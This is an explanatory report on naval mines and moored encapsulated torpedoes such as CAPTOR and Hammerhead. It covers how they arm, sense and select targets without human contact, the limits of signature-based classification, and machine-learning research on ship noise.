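# Undersea weapons that wait for months and decide to attack without communication

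## What these weapons are and why nobody can reach them

A naval mine is an explosive device that a navy lays in the water or on the seabed to damage ships or submarines, or to keep them out of an area. International law does not define the term, so Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), the summary of a workshop of legal experts, uses NATO's definition, which is similar. Unlike most weapons, a mine may lie hidden "for weeks or months until a vessel comes within its lethal range", in the words of Robert Duncan, whose description Hartmann (1975) considered the best available in *Mine Warfare History and Technology*. By then the people who laid it have left, and often they have no means of contacting it. Whether it fires at a given vessel depends on its mechanism and on settings someone chose before it was laid.

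Naval mines are old, cheap and common. About fifty states stock them, according to Goodwin's *An Introduction to Naval Mines and Mine Warfare*, which draws largely on a book by Captain Chris O'Flaherty of the Royal Navy. By Hartmann's count, mines sank or severely damaged 670 ships in the last four and a half months of the American mining campaign against Japan in 1945. Mines can also delay a fleet without sinking anything. In the Korean War, sampans laid mines by night to block the harbour of Wonsan, and a task force of 250 ships carrying 50,000 troops had to wait off the coast for two weeks during clearance.

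### How each weapon reaches its target

A contact mine fires when a vessel touches it. Typically the hull pushes against a horn on the mine's case, which closes an electrical circuit and sets off the charge. A trawler can set it off just as a destroyer can. An influence mine can fire without being touched. A steel hull alters the local magnetic field, engines and propellers make noise, some of that noise shakes the seabed, and the moving hull changes the water pressure. These measurable effects make up the vessel's signature. The mine's target detection device, which consists of sensors and the logic that processes their readings, detects one or more of these effects and determines whether the passing vessel is a target.

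Most mines stay in one place, floating at the end of a cable or lying on the seabed, so each threatens only vessels that come within range of its blast. The explosion sends out a shock wave, and a large charge on the seabed also produces a rising bubble of gas that lifts the vessel's hull and then lets it drop.

A torpedo is a self-propelled underwater weapon, and a homing torpedo steers towards its target using its own sensors. (Older books use the word differently. David Bushnell called the kegs of gunpowder he set adrift against British warships in 1777 torpedoes, and Hartmann treats them as early mines.) An encapsulated torpedo waits in place like a mine. A navy moors a container with a torpedo inside, and when sensors detect a target, the container releases the torpedo to pursue it. The American examples are CAPTOR, from the Cold War, and Hammerhead, now in development. The U.S. Navy's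 *US Navy Mines*, a fact file last updated in May 2025, classes Hammerhead as a moored influence mine, which fits because the weapon stays in place until its sensors respond to a passing submarine. Chatham House classes weapons that release a payload in this way as "rising" mines and notes that navies usually intend them for use against submarines.

### Why a submerged weapon is hard to reach

Seawater conducts electricity and quickly absorbs most radio waves. The loss grows with depth, according to *Vigil finale* (2021), an explainer from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Extremely low frequencies do get through, over thousands of kilometres, but they need enormous antennas and carry only bits per minute, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), a survey of underwater networks. Sound is the only practical wireless link between submerged devices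 more than about 100 metres apart, and *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives the capacity of long-range links as tens to hundreds of bits per second. At a hundred bits per second, a one-megabyte recording of a passing ship would take about 22 hours to send. Sound also arrives late and by several paths at once, and *On the Vulnerability of Underwater Magnetic Induction Communication* (2025) adds that outsiders can overhear or jam underwater links. A mine that relies on staying hidden therefore risks being found when it transmits. Underwater vehicles face the same risk, and *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* (2025) reviews ways of hiding their transmissions in background noise.

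A navy can communicate by cable with mines close to its own shore. Further out, it can send a short coded order to mines that carry an acoustic receiver, as some do. But a mine at long range cannot practically send back the sounds it detects in time for an officer to judge whether a vessel is worth attacking before the vessel has gone. Designers therefore have to build that judgement, or a crude substitute for it, into the weapon.

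### One weapon from laying to removal

Suppose a navy wants to place an encapsulated torpedo where enemy submarines pass on their way out of port. People make all the first choices. Laying mines in enemy-held waters is an aggressive act that leaves a lasting threat, and Goodwin expects it to need careful thought at the most senior levels of government. Once someone has approved the operation, planners choose the place, the number of weapons and the kind of vessel to attack. They can space a minefield so that any ship crossing it has a calculated chance of setting off a mine. They also decide when the weapon will become live and when it will stop being live. Technicians enter these choices as settings, and an aircraft, ship or submarine lays the weapon.

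From that point the weapon works alone. Hartmann writes that a mine must set itself up in position, endure, sense an approaching target and decide what to do about it, all without help. The container first settles and anchors. A safety switch that responds to water pressure can keep it from arming until it is deep enough. An internal clock then counts off the arming delay, a set period in which the weapon cannot fire. According to O'Flaherty, one use of the delay is to let neutral ships leave a port after a warning and before the minefield becomes active. Somebody estimates beforehand how long the ships will need, and the delay ends on schedule whether or not they have left.

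When the delay ends, the arming window opens, and the weapon can fire at any time until the window closes. Nothing happens for almost all of its dwell time, the period for which it stays in place and able to act. The National Research Council's *U.S. Naval Mines and Mining* (2001) lists this endurance among the main advantages of mines, which can stay on station continuously for long periods without tying up a ship or risking a crew. While it waits, a mine has to withstand natural disturbances without firing. Hartmann calls these the "false urges" of the environment. Passing waves, for instance, change the water pressure much as a hull does.

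When a submarine approaches, the sensors register a change, and the target detection device compares it with conditions that people set in advance. Nobody decides whether that particular submarine meets the conditions, and nobody is watching when it does. If the signals don't meet the conditions, the weapon keeps waiting, and unless it has some way of reporting, its owners never learn that anything passed. If the signals match, the container releases the torpedo, which guides itself to the target. The *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (March 2022 edition), which the U.S. Marine Corps shares with the Navy and the Coast Guard, requires torpedoes to be designed to sink or otherwise become harmless if they miss.

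If no target comes, a clock can sterilize the weapon, leaving it permanently unable to fire. The clock may shut down the electrical circuits of a seabed mine, or open a hole in the case of a buoyant one so that it sinks. Some mines destroy themselves instead. As with the arming delay, people choose the date in advance and the mechanism carries it out, regardless of how the war has changed since.

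A sterilized mine may still hold its explosive, so people have to return to remove it. The United States mined Haiphong and other North Vietnamese waters in 1972 and had to clear them in 1973, in Operation End Sweep. Most of the mines had already sterilized themselves by then, according to an article in War on the Rocks, but the clearance forces remained responsible for every mined area. The work is slow, and Goodwin compares it to searching a dark, cluttered room for objects that may not be there. Searchers who find nothing can only estimate the probability that the area is clear.

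### Armed and controllable mines

US doctrine distinguishes armed mines from controllable mines. The U.S. Marine Corps handbook defines an armed mine as one whose safety devices have been removed, or which becomes armed after laying, so that it detonates when its preset conditions are met. A controllable mine has no destructive capability until it receives some form of arming order. The distinction matters legally, chiefly in peacetime, when the United States accepts controllable mines in some waters where it would hardly ever accept armed ones.

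Under the handbook's definition, "controllable" means only that a person arms the mine by sending an order. That person chooses when the mine goes live, but the target detection device picks the vessel. Once the order arrives, the handbook classifies the weapon as an armed mine, and it responds to passing vessels as any other armed mine would. The definition does not require that anyone be able to switch the mine off again, though some designs allow it. A mine with only an arming delay presumably counts as armed from the start, even though it is harmless for the first hours or days, because no further human act is needed before it can attack its first target.

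Other writers use similar terms differently. O'Flaherty uses "controlled" for a mine that an operator can fire on seeing a ship nearby, make inert so that friendly ships can pass, or switch to an autonomous mode in which the mine determines when to explode. A person controls the individual attack only in the first case. Chatham House describes "armed" mines as active ones that explode on contact with any vessel, which fits contact mines but not influence mines with settings for particular targets. The two American definitions are more useful here, although they do not establish who selects the target.

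### The decision to lay and the decision to fire

Every attack by a waiting weapon involves two decisions. First, a commander decides to lay the weapon in a particular place, for a particular period, against a class of vessels. The commander can draw on everything known at the time about the war, the enemy's habits and the neutral traffic in the area. Later, the weapon "decides" to fire at one particular vessel by comparing sensor readings with stored conditions. This comparison involves no understanding, but it determines which vessel is attacked and when, which no person had decided.

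The second decision leaves more open with some weapons than with others. A commander who lays contact mines in effect accepts any vessel that touches one as a target. O'Flaherty writes that modern electronics let designers limit a mine's response to certain types of ship or even to individual ships. The commander's choice then comes much closer to determining which ship is hit, but never fully determines it, because a vessel's signature is evidence of what it is and provides little evidence of what it is doing or whether the war is still on.

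The longer a weapon waits, the more conditions can change after its user chooses a target. Bushnell's kegs missed their targets after drifting for less than two weeks. He released them into the Delaware around Christmas 1777 to drift down on the British warships anchored at Philadelphia. Ice delayed them until 5 January, and the British had moved their ships close to shore because of the same ice, so the kegs floated past. One keg blew up a boat whose occupants had handled it carelessly. Bushnell's choice of target had been sound when he made it, and the firing mechanism worked as he had built it to. A modern mine has far better sensors, but it may have to wait for months.

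A submarine crew firing the same kind of torpedo that a capsule might hold finds a vessel and judges what it is before shooting, and can hold fire if orders change in the meantime. With an encapsulated torpedo, people commit to the attack before any vessel has appeared. The National Research Council suggests that an enemy who has been told of a minefield and sails into it anyway shares responsibility for what follows. This argument has some force where the warning is real and the ship has another route. It has much less in the case of a submarine commander who has had no warning and passes over a weapon whose usefulness depends on his not knowing it is there.

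## Torpedoes in moored capsules, from CAPTOR to Hammerhead

The US Navy designed CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo" and officially the Mark 60 mine, to catch Soviet submarines on their way into the Atlantic. In a European war the United States would have had to supply its allies by sea. The Soviet Northern Fleet, based on the Kola Peninsula near Norway, had the submarines that most threatened this shipping. To reach the shipping lanes, they had to cross the Norwegian Sea and then pass through the GIUK gap, the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, so a barrier there could threaten all of them.

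The Navy's attack submarines were to form most of these barriers. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Sea Control Mission* (1977), the Pentagon had decided in the late 1960s that it needed 60 first-line nuclear submarines, presumably to hold barriers around the world. The budget office thought fewer might be enough if CAPTOR proved more cost-effective than submarines in places such as the gap, and it cited the physicist Richard Garwin in support.

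The outgoing Ford administration had planned to buy eight attack submarines for $2.7 billion in fiscal 1978 dollars, or about $340 million each. At CAPTOR's reported 1978 price of $113,000, the money for one submarine would have bought about 3,000 mines. But a submarine can leave the barrier and do something else, and someone has to lay the mines. A P-3 patrol aircraft could carry six CAPTORs, so laying 3,000 would have taken 500 flights, and the Navy also needed those aircraft to hunt submarines. B-52 bombers and C-5 transports could lay them too, but the Congressional Budget Office was unsure that the United States had enough aircraft to spare and wanted further analysis of how many the job would take.

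A Soviet submarine would have had to get past the barriers, then the patrol aircraft searching the open ocean, then the escorts around each convoy, and face the same risks again on the way home, so no one expected a single barrier to stop every submarine. The budget office cites official projections that this sequence would destroy 70 to 90 per cent of the Soviet submarine force in the first three months of a war. Under such a plan, a mine that misses most of the submarines passing it can still be worth laying, but adding more barriers does not correct the mistake if a mine sinks the wrong submarine.

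### From listening to release

The idea of mooring a torpedo predates CAPTOR. NavWeaps, a reference website on naval weapons, lists the Mark 31, a moored mine containing a torpedo, among American mines from the Second World War, but does not mention the Navy ever using it. The mine division of the Naval Ordnance Laboratory developed CAPTOR three decades later, and Goodyear Aerospace manufactured it.

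Military Periscope, a commercial weapons database, describes a container holding a Mark 46 torpedo, a "threat analyzer" and a library of acoustic signatures. An aircraft, ship or submarine dropped the container into the sea with an anchor attached. On the way down, the anchor separated and sank to the bottom, while the container stopped at a preset depth and floated upright on its mooring.

CAPTOR waited and listened with passive sonar, which picks up sound without sending out any, so listening did not give the mine away. Hartmann, writing while CAPTOR was in development, described mines that could process their sensor readings into one of three results: fire, wait or reject. In CAPTOR, "fire" meant opening the capsule and releasing the torpedo, rather than setting off a charge as in most mines.

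The torpedo then had to find the submarine on its own. A Mark 46 can run a search pattern and home on a target's noise or on echoes of its own sonar pulses. According to the VP-4 Association, a group for veterans of a Navy patrol squadron, the torpedo tracked its target until it hit the hull and exploded. The association also writes that CAPTOR's detection system ignored surface craft and the signatures of friendly submarines. This is best read as the designers' intent, since the association gives no figures on how often the system succeeded.

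### Disagreement about depth

Sources disagree on how deep CAPTOR could go. Many reference entries give a maximum of 1,000 feet (about 300 metres). Fandom's *Mark 60 CAPTOR*, a volunteer-written encyclopedia entry, gives 3,000 feet and lists *The Almanac of Seapower 1987* as its reference. The National Research Council gives a range of 150 to 600 feet.

The council would normally be the best authority of the three, but its figure is doubtful. In the same chapter, it calls CAPTOR a deep-water mine but gives the same range for the littoral sea mine, a proposed replacement meant for shallower coastal waters. The VP-4 Association writes that CAPTOR would have needed conversion to work in such waters. The council also refers once to the "Mk 56 CAPTOR", although the Mark 56 is a separate mine with a magnetic trigger and no torpedo.

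The other two figures may measure different things, since a moored mine has both a capsule depth and an anchor depth. The figures would agree if 1,000 feet was the limit for the capsule and 3,000 feet the limit for the anchor. Much of the seabed in the GIUK gap is more than 1,000 feet down, so a mine that could only be anchored in shallower water would have been a poor choice for the barrier. Anchoring a mine in 3,000 feet of water was feasible, as the Mark 6 of 1917 could be moored at that depth. But none of these sources distinguishes between the two depths, so the conflict remains unresolved.

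### Price and years of service

Goodyear won the CAPTOR contract in 1972, production ran from 1978 to 1986, and the Navy first deployed the mine in 1979. The reported price rose from $113,000 in fiscal 1978 to $377,000 in fiscal 1986. The later figure looks sound, because the Naval Submarine League, which promotes the American submarine force, put the cost at about $350,000 in 1985 prices. US consumer prices rose by roughly two-thirds over those eight years, which explains less than a third of the increase. Some of the rest may reflect different accounting, for instance if only the later figure includes the torpedo.

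In about 1987, the league thought that CAPTOR's high cost and narrow mission limited it to a few regions of the world. By then the Navy had cut back its plans for the mine in favour of other purchases. It had still built what the National Research Council calls a large inventory, chiefly for use in allied and international waters, though no count seems to have been published.

CAPTOR probably remained in service after 2001, although reference works often give its service dates as 1979 to 2001. NavWeaps lists the mine as "still active as of 2001". That year, the National Research Council called it obsolescent and reported that the Navy was withdrawing most of the stock but keeping a small number for an indeterminate period. The Navy may have retired the last ones years later.

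### Why put a torpedo in a mine

The blast of an ordinary mine does serious damage over tens of metres, whereas CAPTOR's torpedo could run 8,000 yards (7.3 kilometres). CAPTOR's effective range would have been shorter than this, because its sonar had to detect the submarine first and the torpedo used up part of its run catching a moving target, but it was still far longer than an ordinary mine's.

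The two stretches of water in the GIUK gap measure about 1,100 kilometres together. By a rough calculation, an unbroken line across them would take 11,000 mines that each covered 50 metres to either side, but only 75 that each covered the torpedo's full run to either side. Planners would have wanted several times that number, to allow for failures, overlap and shorter detection ranges, but the total would still have been in the hundreds.

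The nearest historical comparison is the North Sea Mine Barrage of the First World War, which the United States and Britain laid between Scotland and Norway to keep German submarines out of the Atlantic. By NavWeaps's figures, it used nearly 73,000 mines, sank at least six submarines and damaged about as many again. That is about one submarine sunk for every 12,000 mines, although a barrage can also work by making crews turn back or go around it. Ordinary mines were even less efficient in deep water, because a submarine can pass above or below them as well as between them, whereas a torpedo can change depth to follow it.

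Homing also allows a smaller charge, because the torpedo carries it to the hull. The Mark 46 carried about 44 kilograms of explosive, while the Mark 67 mine, which explodes on the seabed, carries about 230 kilograms according to NavWeaps.

The longer reach also puts other vessels at greater risk. A field of encapsulated torpedoes is dangerous for kilometres beyond the outermost capsule, while the danger from an ordinary minefield ends roughly at its charted edge. More vessels also pass within range of each weapon, which gives its sensors more chances to misidentify one.

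### The capsule chooses when to fire and the torpedo chooses what to hit

The vessel that triggers an ordinary influence mine's target detection device is nearly always the one hit by the explosion, because detection and explosion happen in the same place within moments of each other.

CAPTOR divided the decision to attack between the capsule and the torpedo. The capsule classified a passing vessel as a target or not and, if so, released the torpedo. The torpedo's seeker then selected a target to attack, perhaps minutes later and kilometres away. At 28 knots, the torpedo's lowest speed in published accounts, a full run would have taken about eight and a half minutes. In that time, the submarine that triggered the release could have moved more than a kilometre even at 5 knots, and other vessels could have moved too.

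The torpedo's own search for a target can correct an error by the capsule. The VP-4 Association describes a modified Mark 46 torpedo meant to attack only submerged targets. If the capsule misidentified a freighter as a submarine and released the torpedo, the torpedo should have found no submerged target and run out of fuel, whereas an ordinary mine would have hit the freighter after the same error.

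But a rule about depth cannot distinguish an American submarine from a Soviet one. According to published accounts, the capsule did this using a library of signatures. The accounts don't mention a similar library in the torpedo or explain whether the capsule passed on any information about the vessel it had identified. Sonar echoes would have been little help, since they reveal the presence of a hull but almost nothing about whose it is. If an American submarine had trailed a Soviet one past a capsule, the capsule could have classified the Soviet submarine correctly and the torpedo could then have homed on the American one.

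No source records such an accident, but American submarines would have been in the area. The Navy planned submarine barriers in the Norwegian and Barents Seas, north of the gap, and submarines from American Atlantic ports would have had to cross the gap to get there. A navy can reduce the risk by telling its crews where the mines are and routing them well clear, but it then can't use those waters itself. The National Research Council found that people in the Navy generally believed mines restrict American forces as much as the enemy. The council did not exempt CAPTOR, although the weapon was supposedly selective.

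The second seeker can make mistakes more or less likely, depending on the traffic. Suppose there are *r* wrong releases and *q* correct ones over some period, and the torpedo hits a vessel it should not have hit in a share *s* of the wrong releases and a share *d* of the correct ones. The expected number of wrongful hits is *rs* + *qd*. For a plain mine with the same detector it would be close to *r*, since the mine explodes beside whatever set it off. In an empty ocean *d* is close to zero, and the torpedo makes the weapon safer by screening out some of the capsule's mistakes. Where friendly and hostile submarines operate close together, *d* rises and the advantage can disappear. The comparison assumes that both weapons meet the same traffic, although the one with the longer reach will meet more.

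The extra steps reduce the chance of hitting the intended target. The capsule has to identify the submarine and release the torpedo, which then has to find the submarine and damage it badly enough. If each of these four steps worked nine times in ten, the whole sequence would work about two times in three. In 1977 the Congressional Budget Office made the same general point about all submarine hunting, noting that the target may detect the attack and evade, the equipment may fail, or the torpedo may hit without destroying the submarine.

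Nobody could intervene between the two stages. A submarine crew can keep steering a wire-guided torpedo, such as the Navy's Mark 48, after launch. CAPTOR had no crew steering its torpedo by wire, and none of the published accounts mentions a way to call it back.

### No public record of how well it worked

CAPTOR's performance in trials therefore matters, but the published accounts contain almost nothing about it. The National Research Council, NavWeaps and the VP-4 Association report neither how often the capsule identified the right vessel nor how many torpedoes still ran properly after months in the sea. Such figures exist for some older mines. NavWeaps records that 4 to 8 per cent of early Mark 6 mines in the North Sea barrage exploded shortly after crews laid them.

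Combat is unlikely to have provided evidence of how well CAPTOR worked. The National Research Council wrote in 2001 that the United States had attempted no significant mining since 1972, seven years before CAPTOR entered service. The Navy must have tested the weapon before buying it in quantity, but the results may still be classified or may be in programme documents from the 1970s. The council also mentions long-standing controversies over whether the Navy's methods for measuring minefield effectiveness were correct, so even good trial results would have needed careful reading.

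Without such a record, the claim that CAPTOR could ignore friendly submarines rests on descriptions of its design. The claim is plausible for a submarine that sounded like its signature in the library, but less so for one that entered service after the library was compiled or one that was damaged and noisy.

### The gap before Hammerhead

CAPTOR's purpose largely disappeared with the Soviet Union, as the Navy lost interest in hunting submarines in deep water and in the mines that did so. The National Research Council counted about 240 person-years of government work on mine development in 1987 and 36 in 2000, with none planned for 2002. Mining also lacked a natural sponsor, because Air Force bombers would have laid most of the mines and the Navy office responsible for them was more concerned with clearing other countries' mines.

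As a possible successor to CAPTOR, the Navy considered a littoral sea mine for depths of about 150 to 600 feet that would attack both ships and submarines. One option was a modified CAPTOR. The Navy cancelled the littoral mine programme in favour of SUBSTRIKE, a mine for use only against submarines, which had no funding either. In 2001 the council found no funded plans for any new medium- or deep-water mine and warned that the country's naval mining capability was vanishing.

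By 2025 the U.S. Navy had returned to the encapsulated torpedo. Its fact file of May that year lists the Hammerhead Encapsulated Effector among its active development programmes, for use in intermediate and deep water, but does not define these depths. If "intermediate" means what it meant for the littoral sea mine, Hammerhead would cover the waters planned for that weapon as well as those for which the Navy built CAPTOR.

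The published description is only two sentences long and omits most of the details needed to judge the weapon. The Navy does not state how long Hammerhead can wait, which torpedo it carries or how far that torpedo can run. The description mentions detecting "passing submarines" but does not explain how the weapon classifies them, or whether it can tell a hostile submarine from a friendly or neutral one. It gives no arming delay and no date or mechanism for sterilization, and does not say whether anyone can switch the weapon off remotely.

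Hammerhead may have these features even though the public fact file omits them, since the Navy has obvious reasons to keep the details of a weapon's logic secret. But CAPTOR is not a reliable guide to the missing details. The two weapons work on the same broad principle, but almost half a century of progress in electronics separates them. Hammerhead's designers could have used that progress to make the weapon more selective, to make it last longer, or to let it detect quieter submarines while accepting more false alarms, and the fact file does not show which they chose.

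### The Mark 67 and Mark 68

The fact file also covers two mines that a navy can place secretly in shallow water, neither of which launches a torpedo at its target. The Mark 67 Submarine Launched Mobile Mine is an old Mark 37 torpedo body fitted with a mine warhead and a target detection device. A submarine fires it from a torpedo tube at a safe distance from the harbour or channel to be mined. The weapon follows a programmed course to its position, stops its motor, settles on the bottom and then works like any other influence mine.

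The Mark 67 travels to its position before it starts waiting, whereas an encapsulated torpedo waits in place and travels only when it attacks. People therefore decide where the Mark 67 goes, and it runs there while they still know roughly what the situation is. After that it can harm only a vessel that comes close to it. The main new risk is that it stops in the wrong place, since the submarine that fired it is too far away to check.

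The Navy first deployed the Mark 67 in 1987 and still listed it as in service in May 2025. The National Research Council called its technology obsolete in 2001, when the Mark 67 was the only American mine that a submarine could lay covertly from a distance. The Navy had planned to buy more than 250 in 1987, according to the Naval Submarine League, which believed that the programme had since been cancelled. A proposed successor would have used the larger Mark 48 torpedo to carry two mines to separate places. The National Research Council, which examined the Navy's programmes directly, reports that the successor was cancelled, although NavWeaps describes it at one point as recently placed in service.

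The Mark 68 Clandestine Delivered Mine was in development alongside Hammerhead. It is an influence mine that lies on the bottom in shallow water, and it reuses warheads from the Mark 67 so that the Navy can field it quickly. Unless the Navy has spare warheads, each new Mark 68 will mean one fewer Mark 67. The fact file does not explain how the Navy will deliver it, beyond what the word "clandestine" implies. (The number can mislead anyone searching older books. An earlier Mark 68, which the Navy cancelled in 1978, was to have been a moored mine that rose towards its target by rocket.)

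### Laying by uncrewed vehicles

A large uncrewed submarine could lay mines without risking a crew, and the Navy appears to have this in mind for Hammerhead, though the public evidence is thin. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) says that the Orca, an uncrewed American submarine weighing more than 50 tons, "specializes in Hammerhead mine deployment on the seabed" and can also carry other payloads. The paper is about the political effects of autonomous weapons and has only one sentence on this, citing a 2023 work by O'Rourke. It does not claim that an Orca has ever laid a Hammerhead, or explain how it would do so. The Navy's fact file does not mention uncrewed vehicles in connection with Hammerhead.

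Simmons-Edler and colleagues also report that Chinese military descriptions of uncrewed underwater and surface vessels include minelaying and targeting based on machine learning. They regard existing mines and torpedoes as very simple autonomous weapons, a classification that matters for the legal and policy reviews such weapons must pass.

If an uncrewed submarine lays encapsulated torpedoes, three machines will act in turn. The vehicle will navigate to the site and release the capsule, the capsule will identify a target, and the torpedo will find something to hit. People could still control the first step, because the vehicle can surface and radio for instructions before it releases anything. But the crew of a minelayer can see that a fishing fleet has moved into the area, or that the position is wrong, and decide to bring the weapons home. An uncrewed vehicle would do this only if its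 designers had foreseen the problem or if someone ashore received enough information to notice it.

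## How a mine decides that a vessel is a target

The target detection device in an influence mine, or in a capsule holding a torpedo, applies a preset rule to only a few measurements, which rise and fall over seconds or minutes as a vessel passes. How often the rule selects the right vessel depends partly on the physics of signatures and partly on the local traffic, which the designer does not control.

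### What the sensors measure

A magnetic sensor measures mainly the Earth's field, which a ship's hull adds to or subtracts from as it passes nearby.

A mine's acoustic sensor is a hydrophone, or underwater microphone. According to NavWeaps, acoustic mines respond to certain frequencies, usually those of propellers, engines and sonar. Frequency reveals more about a vessel than loudness does. A four-bladed propeller turning twice a second beats the water eight times a second, and engines and pumps add steady tones. Analysts can use these frequencies to work out the number of propeller shafts and the vessel's speed, as Tyagi explains in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026).

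A seismic sensor has to touch the seabed to measure vibration in it, so it suits a mine lying on the bottom better than a capsule floating on a cable. The vibration comes from the same machinery as the noise in the water, so seismic and acoustic readings will often match, even when both lead the mine to misidentify the vessel.

A pressure sensor measures the weight of water above it. Water speeds up as it flows under a moving hull, and its pressure drops slightly until the ship has gone by. The drop is larger for bigger, faster ships and smaller in deeper water.

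American designers in the Second World War also considered gravity, light, cosmic rays and electric potential, Hartmann writes, and rejected them as less practical.

Designers combine sensors mainly because each one responds to things other than ships. Waves could trigger the wartime pressure mechanism, so the Americans paired it with a magnetic detector and had the mine ignore either signal unless the other accompanied it. If waves tripped a pressure sensor in one hour out of 100, and natural magnetic disturbances independently tripped a magnetic sensor equally often, both would trip in the same hour only once in 10,000 hours. Requiring both signals also makes the mine miss more targets. If each sensor detects 95 per cent of targets and their misses are unrelated, both will detect the same target only about 90 per cent of the time.

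That gain depends on the false signals having separate causes. A neutral freighter is made of steel, makes noise and pushes water aside, so it can trigger every sensor at once. Combining sensors therefore prevents false alarms from the weather much better than it prevents attacks on the wrong ship.

### From a magnetic needle to digital logic

In November 1939 the British found and took apart a German magnetic mine that had landed on mudflats in the Thames estuary. Its firing device was a magnetic needle on a pivot. The Earth's magnetic field varies from place to place, so after the mine settled, clockwork adjusted a set of springs until they balanced the needle against the local field. The mine used a single threshold, so any vessel overhead that changed the field enough to upset this balance would set it off.

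The next sensor came out of the effort to protect ships. Navies were reducing the magnetism of their hulls, and they measured the result by passing ships over a small coil of wire on the seabed. A coil produces a voltage only when the field through it changes, so it does not respond to the steady field of the Earth and needs no adjustment for it. The voltage also varies over time, and designers could require it to have the shape a ship would cause. Hartmann dates the beginning of signal processing in mines to this step. Later American wartime mines had amplifiers and circuits that could detect the peak of a signal, or a second peak. Some also counted ships and fired only after a set number had passed.

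A single coil would have set off a moored mine, because the mine swings on its cable and changes the coil's angle to the Earth's magnetic field. Designers solved this by mounting three coils at right angles and adding the squares of their outputs. The sum measures the total field, which stays the same however the mine turns. The American Mark 56, a moored mine that the Navy first deployed in 1966, works this way, according to NavWeaps.

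Sensors had become interchangeable by the time of the Mark 52, a post-war American mine that lay on the bottom. It came in an acoustic version, a magnetic version, two versions that paired the magnetic sensor with another, and one that combined magnetic, acoustic and pressure sensors. All had the same case, and the instruments sat on a removable rack. In the 1960s a new type of magnetic sensor cut the size and power needs of magnetic detection by a factor of at least ten, which matters for a weapon that runs on batteries for months.

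In 1975 Hartmann described mines whose electronics could distinguish a target from a decoy and from the background. A digital target detection device converts sensor readings into numbers and applies rules to them, so designers can revise the rules without building a new sensor. The device can also compare a reading with stored signatures, which the magnetic needle in early mines could not do, but it still relies on the same few physical effects.

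### Why one reading is ambiguous

From far enough away, a ship's magnetism resembles that of a bar magnet, which physicists call a dipole. The strength of a dipole's field is proportional to its magnetic moment, *m*, which measures how strong the magnet is, and falls with the cube of the distance, *r*:

field ∝ *m* / *r*³

A vessel's magnetic field is eight times as strong at half the distance. A large ship passing 100 metres from the sensor can therefore give the same reading as a much smaller vessel, with one-eighth of the magnetic moment, passing 50 metres away.

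The way the reading changes over time may not distinguish a vessel with a large magnetic moment from a closer, slower one with a smaller moment. If a vessel travels in a straight line at speed *v*, its distance from the mine at time *t* before or after its closest approach is the square root of *r*² + *v*²*t*², where *r* is now the closest distance. Halving both *r* and *v* halves the vessel's distance at every moment and leaves its direction from the mine unchanged. A vessel with one-eighth of the magnetic moment, at half the distance and half the speed, therefore produces the same curve.

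This assumes that the two vessels are magnetised in the same direction and that both are far from the mine compared with their own length. The field close to a real hull has more structure than a dipole's, which a designer can use to help distinguish the vessels. Adding an acoustic sensor can also help, because two vessels that match magnetically may have different propeller tones.

Loudness has a similar problem, because a faint sound can come from a loud freighter far away or from a quiet submarine nearby. The water makes this worse. Temperature, salinity, depth and the type of seabed all affect how sound travels, as Eberlin notes in *L'identification acoustique sous-marine des navires-hôpitaux*, a 1988 article for the International Committee of the Red Cross. In the article's tests of a towed sound transmitter meant to identify hospital ships, a submarine off Norway detected the signal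 from 8.5 nautical miles away, in poor conditions for sound. Another, off southern Spain, detected the same type of transmitter from more than 25 nautical miles away.

### Telling a vessel from the sea, and a submarine from a ship

A decision to fire at the intended target combines four judgments: whether a vessel is present, whether it is a submarine or a surface ship, what class it belongs to, and whether it is a lawful enemy target. A mine may make only some of them. The needle mine of 1939 detected only whether something magnetic had passed, and its users made the other judgments in advance by choosing where to lay it.

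Signatures are most reliable for judging whether a vessel is present. In *QiandaoEar22*, Du and Hong (2024) distinguished ship noise from background noise in over 99 per cent of cases, although all their recordings came from one Chinese lake.

Even this judgment can fail on a large scale. On 4 August 1972, American aircrews watching the coast of North Vietnam saw dozens of mines explode with no ship to explain it. Knipp, Fraser and colleagues (2018), in *On the little-known consequences*, found that the US Navy had attributed the explosions to a solar storm, and they judged this consistent with the storm's other effects on Earth. Many of the mines responded to changes in the magnetic field, which the storm had disturbed. The Navy's investigation concluded that the storm had probably caused more than 4,000 detonations, according to Griffin (2018), in *Powerful solar storm likely detonated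 mines during Vietnam War*. Mines that also required a ship's noise would probably not have fired. The event also shows that one cause can trigger thousands of identical mines at once, so errors across a minefield need not be independent.

Whether the vessel is a submarine is harder to judge, and there is much less public evidence on this. The obvious physical difference is depth, but a mine cannot determine depth from the strength of a magnetic reading alone or the loudness of a sound alone. Submarines are also built to be quiet. No public trial results show how often CAPTOR correctly distinguished them from surface craft.

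Civilian research cannot fill the gap because researchers label their recordings by matching them with the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio broadcasts in which ships give their identity, type and position. A submerged submarine does not broadcast AIS. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes the largest of the recent collections. None of its 24 AIS labels is for submarines, and the label "Military" covers about 11 of some 3,100 labelled hours. Navies have their own recordings of submarines but do not publish them.

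### What machine learning can tell from ship noise

Researchers have tested classification by sound much more thoroughly, at least for civilian vessels. For years a standard test was DeepShip, 47 hours of recordings from 265 cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs in Canada's Strait of Georgia. Two much larger collections appeared in 2026. *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,460 hours of ship noise from 4,218 vessels. Cao and colleagues published 4,521 hours, including recordings of several ships passing at once. All three collections use hydrophones from the same Canadian observatory, so the newer two add many more ships and hours but much less variety in the waters recorded.

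The highest published scores look almost perfect. In *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on 300,000 hours of human speech and retrained it on ship noise. It reached 99.3 per cent accuracy on DeepShip and 99.1 per cent on ShipsEar, a small collection of recordings from the Spanish port of Vigo. With one second of sound, it was about 96 per cent accurate.

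These scores probably overstate how well the model would classify a ship that was not in its training data. Huang and colleagues cut the recordings into five-second clips and split them into training and test sets, but they do not report keeping all clips of a vessel in the same set. If clips from one passage are in both sets, a model can score well by recognising the individual ship, or even that day's background noise, without learning what tankers have in common.

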